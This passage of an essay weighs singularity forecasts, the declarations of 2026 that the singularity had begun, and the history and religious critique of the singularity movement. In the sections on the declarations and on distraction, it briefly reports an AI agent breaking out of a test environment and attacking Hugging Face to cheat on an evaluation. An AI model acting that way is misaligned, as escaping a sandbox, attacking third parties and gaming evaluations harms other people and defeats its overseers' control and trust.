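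The volunteers agreed unanimously that five of the predictions for 2019 were false. All five concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images or a fully convincing sense of touch at a distance. They gave one of the best scores to a prediction that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. Another commenter noticed that Kurzweil tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and does much better with software. Speech recognition and machine translation, for example, did become good enough, though only shortly before 2019.

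If that pattern holds, his date for human-level AI is more credible than his date for the singularity. The first is mainly a prediction about software, but for the second he expects nanotechnology and brain implants to join people to computers, and he has usually got predictions of that kind wrong.

Kurzweil would probably not count a short delay as a failure. In a film he made about the singularity, an AI character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029, losing Kurzweil his bet with Kapor, and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil argues that his view of the future would still be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair answer to Kapor, but a forecaster who allows himself extra years should say in advance how many, so that his prediction can be shown to be wrong.

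### What researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers show what people outside the singularity movement think, although the answers have changed considerably. In the survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The AI researcher Katja Grace and colleagues have since surveyed larger groups. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they contacted people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. One question described an argument for an intelligence explosion, that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct (12% "quite likely" and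 17% likely), 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely (24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely). A person could believe in Good's feedback loop and still reject this argument if they expected the speed-up to take ten years.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 when the same question was asked a year earlier. When they asked instead when every human occupation would be fully automatable, the date was 2116. Machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presented the survey as new when a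 journal published it, but the answers predate most of the progress this section describes.

A more recent panel gives similar dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a system on the market that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

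The 2050 date makes the panel look more confident than it was, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of it falls by 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Another of the panel's questions used a scale of technological importance on which electricity ranks at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of human life on Earth, so level 10 is roughly what he predicted. The experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and the superforecasters gave it 8.5%.

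*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is, when it might happen and how dangerous it would be. Many of them consider automating AI research the field's most urgent risk. Because the interviewees were hand-picked, their answers cannot be compared directly with the 2017 percentages.

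### How far to trust the forecasts

Experts have recently predicted slower progress in AI than has occurred. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos could manage tasks of 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a larger error. The median expert had expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems shortly after the survey.

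*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. These results are a reason to move the survey dates earlier, but it is unclear by how much, because a forecaster can be wrong about next year's benchmarks and still be right about the decade in which machines will match people at everything.

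Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were only loosely connected to views of the long run, as people with very different long-run views predicted much the same for that year. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who made forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks as a group, and their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that those who expected such AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

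The best-informed forecasters of late 2026 mostly expect major advances in AI within a few years. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to the news site Digg. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

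The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Epoch AI had earlier cited Erdil as arguing for a wait of several decades, so Erdil also seems to have moved to an earlier date.

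In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the earliest date of any precisely defined forecast. They predict when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep its AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, gave even odds of it happening before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They changed their minds because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled, so the new date depends heavily on one very uncertain estimate.

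### The declarations of 2026

Some prominent people think the singularity has already begun. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". In August Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", though they admitted that the term was fuzzy. Hassabis was less definite and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

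Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, connects the remark to an incident the week before, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk repeated his own claim at about the same time. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！*, a Chinese report, lists the five events Musk was responding to. Two were about computer security, including the break-out, and three were results in mathematics.

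In a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful case that the singularity is under way. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defines the singularity as the point at which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and says there is now convincing evidence that it has begun. Besides mathematics, he cites viruses that researchers designed with AI, largely AI-designed drugs that are in trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

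Four of these six men lead or helped found companies that develop AI, and all of them gain if investors believe that AI is changing everything. They may still be right, and by Todd's count people in their position have lately forecast better than the experts. But their interest in what investors believe is a reason to judge their claims by the evidence rather than by how many famous people agree.

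### The evidence from mathematics

The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July a counterexample found with AI showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial equations can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems.

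These results meet Clark's definition within mathematics. Kahn says that people may need months or years to work through the proofs, and that some mathematicians are grieving for the discoveries they will no longer make. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a *Le Monde* headline in which a researcher says that OpenAI has "annihilated" a whole field.

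Clark's mathematical examples are weaker evidence about science as a whole, because mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify. Clark's other examples still have to go through experiments and clinical trials. His wording is also more modest than his conclusion, since he writes of "first signs" that AI may be capable of frontier science and expects the general speed-up "in the coming years". He argues that AI can reverse the long decline in research productivity, but he gives examples of discoveries and no measurement showing that the decline has ended.

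### The evidence from business

Stripe's evidence comes from its own customers. Kahn reports that from January the number of companies formed through Atlas, a Stripe service for setting up American corporations, more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, the largest jump the company has seen. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage.

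The national changes are much smaller. The Nasdaq Economic Institute found that new one-person firms in the United States had risen by 20% since 2025, while the number of new firms with more people had stayed roughly flat. If Atlas more than doubled in that time, much of its growth must reflect the kind of founder who uses it, or customers it won from competitors. The institute attributes the rise in one-person firms to AI agents letting one person run a company without hiring. That would be an important change in how people work, but more new firms do not necessarily mean more output, and one good year cannot show whether growth is accelerating.

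### Which claims the evidence meets

Kurzweil's claim about accelerating change fits 2026 fairly well, at least in AI, where progress has been exponential and has recently sped up. But an exponential curve has no special point, so the claim can't show that the singularity began on 1 January. Kurzweil still dates the singularity to 2045, and the merger of people with computers that he predicts has not happened.

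By Vinge's standard, the singularity has not begun. He required a mind greater than a human's, and although AI now beats the best mathematicians at some problems, people still outperform it at other kinds of work, including choosing what to research. He also said that people would have to discard their models of the world. Forecasters have been wrong about AI, but they have consistently expected progress too late, so they can correct for the error by predicting earlier dates. The people who say the singularity has arrived don't act as if the future were unknowable. Altman predicts that it will be "hugely positive", and the Collisons are planning their business around it.

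Vinge described signs that the singularity was approaching, and some of them look familiar. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, radical ideas to spread faster, and the notion of a singularity to become "a commonplace". The declarations fit the last sign, but it is weak evidence because ordinary hype would also make the notion commonplace. Together, the signs fit Hassabis's "foothills" better than Musk's claim that the singularity has arrived. Vinge thought the event itself would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he wondered what the world would be like a month or two afterwards, or even a day or two. By contrast, eleven months after the Collisons' date, their main evidence is that more people are starting companies.

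Nobody outside the leading companies can fully check whether an intelligence explosion has begun. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that part of Good's loop is working, but it covers too short a time to show whether the pace is still rising. The mathematical results do not settle the question, because proving theorems is not the same as designing better AI. Similarly, Klainerman writes that coding agents that rewrite and improve themselves "do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect the explosion very soon, put it in 2027.

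Other people apply tests that are not part of any of the three claims. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face incident was not the singularity because the AI had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself. He is right that people had given the AI its task, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. But Good's machine could start an intelligence explosion while doing exactly what its owners asked, so an AI's lack of its own goals would not rule one out.

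Altman's version is the hardest to test. In a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he describes a gradual change in which each new ability soon feels routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that any new AI ability can then count as a sign that the singularity has arrived, and that life going on as normal fits the description too. Altman does not seem to use the word consistently. In July he said that people were in the singularity, but *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by December he was saying they were on the eve of it. AI had become more capable in the meantime, so under a fixed definition his claim should have moved in the other direction.

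## The singularity as a movement and a belief

The idea of the singularity spread through enthusiasts, science fiction and business long before many academics took it up, which helps to explain both its influence and the suspicion it attracts. In the mid-1990s, many of its keenest believers belonged to an email list. Most of the people who declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun were heads of technology companies.

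### From an email list to Singularity University

The futurists Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They called their movement Extropian, after a word coined as the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of a 2025 book by Adam Becker, the subjects promised in the first issue included AI, life extension, space colonies and libertarian politics. More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and its email list became more influential than the magazine. Bostrom was active on the list as a graduate student. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose members hoped to overcome ageing and the limits of human intelligence through technology.

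An Extropian called Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. The term was familiar on the list by November 2000, when *A harrumph at the Singularity* (Fehlinger, 2000) referred to "Singularitarian thinking (as it is known around here)". The word also came to mean an activist who tries to bring about a singularity that benefits people. This activism fits Good's claim better than the strong form of Vinge's, because people cannot steer towards an outcome they cannot foresee.

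Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to make the singularity happen sooner. *Against the singularity hypothesis* quotes him as declaring that reaching it as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life". Within a year he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to working out how to make one friendly. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

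The institute also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Chalmers says an invitation to speak at the 2009 summit in New York spurred him to think further about the subject. His paper, which brought the singularity into academic philosophy, therefore came partly out of the movement.

Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University in 2008 on a NASA research campus in California, with money from Google. Despite its name, it offered only short courses, lasting nine weeks for graduates and ten days for executives. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci reports in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 graduate places. Executives came to learn how new technology might change their industries over the next five to ten years. Their courses turned Kurzweil's claim about accelerating change into business advice and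 had little to do with machines that redesign themselves.

### Why academics stayed away

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that philosophers and AI researchers had mostly ignored the singularity, perhaps because it seemed so speculative. He noted a few exceptions, such as the symposia on superintelligent machines that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000.

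AI researchers had another reason for skepticism, because their field seemed to be moving slowly. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, most of them leading AI researchers. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems.

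The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman stressed how different the two situations were. The biologists faced a fast-moving technology and had recently suspended some of their experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing.

The panel wanted to tell the public why scientists felt comfortable, but its interim report does not give their reasons. The panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", though some members asked for research to define the term better.

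Within five years, according to Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion*, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had come to see progress as accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. Researchers had spent decades developing planning and reasoning methods that relied on some other system to supply visual and auditory input, and neural networks could now do so. Selman adds that the field had not predicted this advance. The panel's scepticism is therefore better evidence of the state of AI in 2009 than of whether Good's mechanism works.

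The panel did have a lasting effect. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the long-running project of that name to the panel.

Philosophers took up the subject in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which gave two issues to Chalmers's paper, its 26 commentaries and his 2012 reply. In the same year, *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the panel's report, Horvitz and Selman (2012), with a comment that no one needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, since more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. These publications probably converted few sceptics, but they gave them specific premises to attack. Before that, an academic could dismiss the whole subject as science fiction without saying which step of the argument was wrong.

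### Donors and AI companies

Thorstad says the idea also had a significant effect on philanthropy through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donors can do the most good. He thinks it contributed to a shift in giving from global health and development towards preventing catastrophes such as human extinction caused by self-improving AI.

Thorstad writes that the singularity hypothesis has influenced discussions of AI risk at organisations including research centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, as well as Anthropic, AI Impacts and Redwood Research. People who already take an intelligence explosion seriously therefore do much of the research on whether one is coming. This is no reason to reject their measurements, but checks by outsiders would be useful.

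Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of nanotechnology research, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with persuading Congress to double the field's funding. This probably gives them too much credit, because many supporters of nanotechnology had no interest in the singularity. But a congressional committee discussed the singularity in a 2007 report on nanotechnology, so the idea had at least reached people who decide budgets.

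The movement's influence can be seen in AI companies. In 2012, Google's co-founder Larry Page invited Kurzweil to become a director of engineering there. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find the movement's reasoning in Sam Altman's phrase "Moore's Law for everything" and in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman distances himself from the movement, but they read him as still treating the growth of computer hardware as part of a wider exponential pattern that will continue until people can barely control it.

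Fisher and Severini also argue that such beliefs create competition, because a company that expects AI to transform the world has a strong reason to build it first. Vinge thought competition would make the singularity inevitable, and if Fisher and Severini are right, believing him makes that competition fiercer.

### The rapture for nerds

A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. People often repeat it as "the rapture of the nerds". Some Christians believe that Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven in an event called the Rapture. The joke expresses a common criticism, that the singularity is a religious hope in technical form.

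Geraci has made this comparison in the most detail. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in popular books about AI, mainly those by Moravec and Kurzweil. His 2010 article adds a fourth parallel, inevitability.

| Apocalyptic belief | Counterpart in Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| The faithful feel alienated in a world ruled by evil | The mind is trapped in a body that learns slowly, forgets and dies |
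| God will soon establish a heavenly kingdom | Intelligent machines will create a virtual paradise |
| The faithful will receive purified, immortal bodies | People will copy their minds into machines and live forever |
| The outcome is part of God's plan | The outcome follows from the laws of evolution and technology |

Kurzweil fits this pattern closely and is fairly open about it. He has called his work a "spiritual quest", and he answered "Not yet" when a film-maker asked him whether God exists.

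Kurzweil was 22 when his father died of a heart attack in 1970, and Becker reports that this loss first drew him to the possibilities of future technology. Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from his father's grave and memories from his own brain to produce a program he can talk to. He argues that this program would be more like his father than his father would be if he were still alive.

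Kurzweil hopes to avoid death. In 2024 he said that by 2029 medical progress would give diligent people back a year of life for every year that passed, and that after 2029 it would give back more than a year. In 2009 he had predicted that technology would restore him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. Becker notes that this does not seem to have happened. Kurzweil also expects that once people have merged with their machines, intelligence will spread through space, turning matter into computers until the universe "wakes up". Becker finds this monstrous because it would destroy nature on the largest possible scale.

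Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had attacked the same outlook from inside the computer industry. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called it "cybernetic totalism". He wrote that its adherents believed that people are only patterns of information, and that computers would suddenly transform or end human life, perhaps in 2020. He compared their sense of historical destiny to Marxism.

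But Lanier's main argument was practical. He said that software was not keeping up with hardware. For example, a laptop in 1990 took about an hour to index its files, but his far faster laptop in 2000 had to run overnight, because it held many more files and its disk's capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it. He saw no evidence that people could write software able to design its own successor. This argument is much weaker now that AI systems write and test software for building other AI systems.

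Lanier's warning about responsibility has held up better. He wrote that "treating technology as if it were autonomous is the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". An executive who believes superintelligence is inevitable can build it without feeling responsible for the decision.

Some believers accepted parts of this criticism, so the movement was less uniform than the word "totalism" suggests. Anders Sandberg (2000) admitted on the Extropians' list that there was "an awful amount of badly thought out fluff" on the subject, and that he had written some of it. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that it was wrong to treat subjective experience as unreal or unimportant.

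### What the comparison with religion can explain

The comparison with religion helps explain who believes in the singularity and why the idea spread. The promise of escaping death is attractive whatever the evidence for it, and Geraci argues that familiar religious themes gave the popular books cultural authority. He contrasts these books with popular books on robotics in Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots and where the books are not driven by the same hope of salvation. But he admits that research on other religious cultures has barely begun.

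Geraci's evidence about the books' reach is mixed. In a survey he promoted on robotics websites, 30% of enthusiasts had read at least one of them, though this does not show that they believed what they read. Many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci that they had never discussed these ideas.

Believers sometimes state the motive themselves. In Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, one commentator warned about the long history of such hopes of salvation, then said he believed in a coming singularity anyway because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept".

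None of this shows whether the mechanism works. Whether AI improves faster than AI research gets harder depends on facts about research, not on anyone's hopes. Kurzweil's grief may explain why he began plotting trends, but it can't explain why he was right that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper and wrong that its price would fall ever faster.

Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, does treat the resemblance as evidence against the forecasts. He points out that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, and asks why these should be different. His argument deserves some weight against forecasts of mind uploading and immortality, for which there is little direct evidence. It is weaker against forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because AI researchers, unlike ancient prophets, can measure whether their systems are improving and whether those systems speed up research.

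Defenders can also reply that Good and Vinge described dangers as well as rewards. Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, which does sound like a hope of salvation, but he made the benefits depend on people being able to control the machine. Vinge wrote in the abstract of his 1993 essay that soon after superhuman intelligence arrived, "the human era will be ended".

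This reply is weaker than it looks, because religious apocalypses also involve destruction. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) applies Geraci's reading to current hopes for AI and describes the fear that superintelligence will destroy everyone as another apocalyptic tendency. The more important difference is that apocalyptic writers promise that the faithful will be saved, while Good and Vinge promise nobody safety. Wishful thinking therefore explains their arguments poorly, though it may explain part of Kurzweil's.

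Belief can still distort the evidence indirectly. In his 2014 book, Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about dates and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of the people contacted for the most recent survey replied, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators. If many of those conference respondents already accepted the movement's ideas, the results partly reflected those beliefs. This criticism is useful because it identifies a specific bias that a better survey could avoid.

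### Does the idea distract from present harms?

Horvitz and Selman complained that futurists and the public focused on radical outcomes and overlooked more immediate problems. Their panel recommended work on privacy, on cooperation between people and machines, and on criminals who might use AI to write better computer viruses. Thorstad adds bias, a lack of transparency and disruption to jobs, and thinks there is better evidence for all three than for a singularity. Some of the critics Geraci cites argue that hoping for a life inside machines leads people to value their bodies and the present world less.

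Chalmers makes the usual argument that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion deserves some thought, because one could cure all known diseases or end the human race. This doesn't justify unlimited attention, and the right amount also depends on whether early work would help. Thorstad argues that if superintelligence is far off, today's safety research may be useless by the time it arrives, just as methods designed for the rule-based programs of the past may not help with neural networks. Later generations might also be richer and better informed.

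The charge of distraction is strongest for money, since a donor cannot spend the same dollar on AI safety and on global health. It is weaker for research, because some of the same methods would help with both ordinary and catastrophic failures. Horvitz and Selman's panel doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, but it still recommended better ways to understand and verify how complex systems behave. Keeping AI under control has also become a present problem, since an AI agent broke out of a test environment and attacked another company in July 2026.

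### Believers and sceptics

Fisher and Severini divide participants in the debate about AI's future into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", each strong or weak. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he thinks a transformation is inevitable, while Bostrom, a weak one, thinks it only likely. Modis, a weak skeptic, is willing to make long-range forecasts but expects growth to level off. The philosopher Margaret Boden, who sat on the AAAI panel, is a strong skeptic who doubts that such forecasts are worth making.

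They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and what shape technological growth takes. In their view, science cannot prove any of the answers, so AI researchers have no special authority and experts from other fields should join the debate.

Sceptics rely on assumptions of this kind too. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. By early 2025 use had reached about 92% in the United States and was still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional, but the error shows that an S-curve is no safer than an exponential if nobody knows the ceiling.

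Fisher and Severini get some support from the forecasts for 2025, which barely reflected people's long-run views. But they go too far in saying that the answers cannot be proved, because some of the disagreement is about testable claims. One example is a claim they quote from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that where there is no good information about what counts as success, AI has to learn from what people do and so will not outperform them.

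Acemoglu expects AI to do worse at tasks where success is hard to define. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 do not refute him, because a computer can check a proof. Choosing which research problems to pursue is a much better test, since success is hard to define and may take years to recognise. Anthropic reports that its models still lag at this. If a later model chose problems better than the best researchers do, Acemoglu would be wrong, and one of the strongest reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion would no longer hold.
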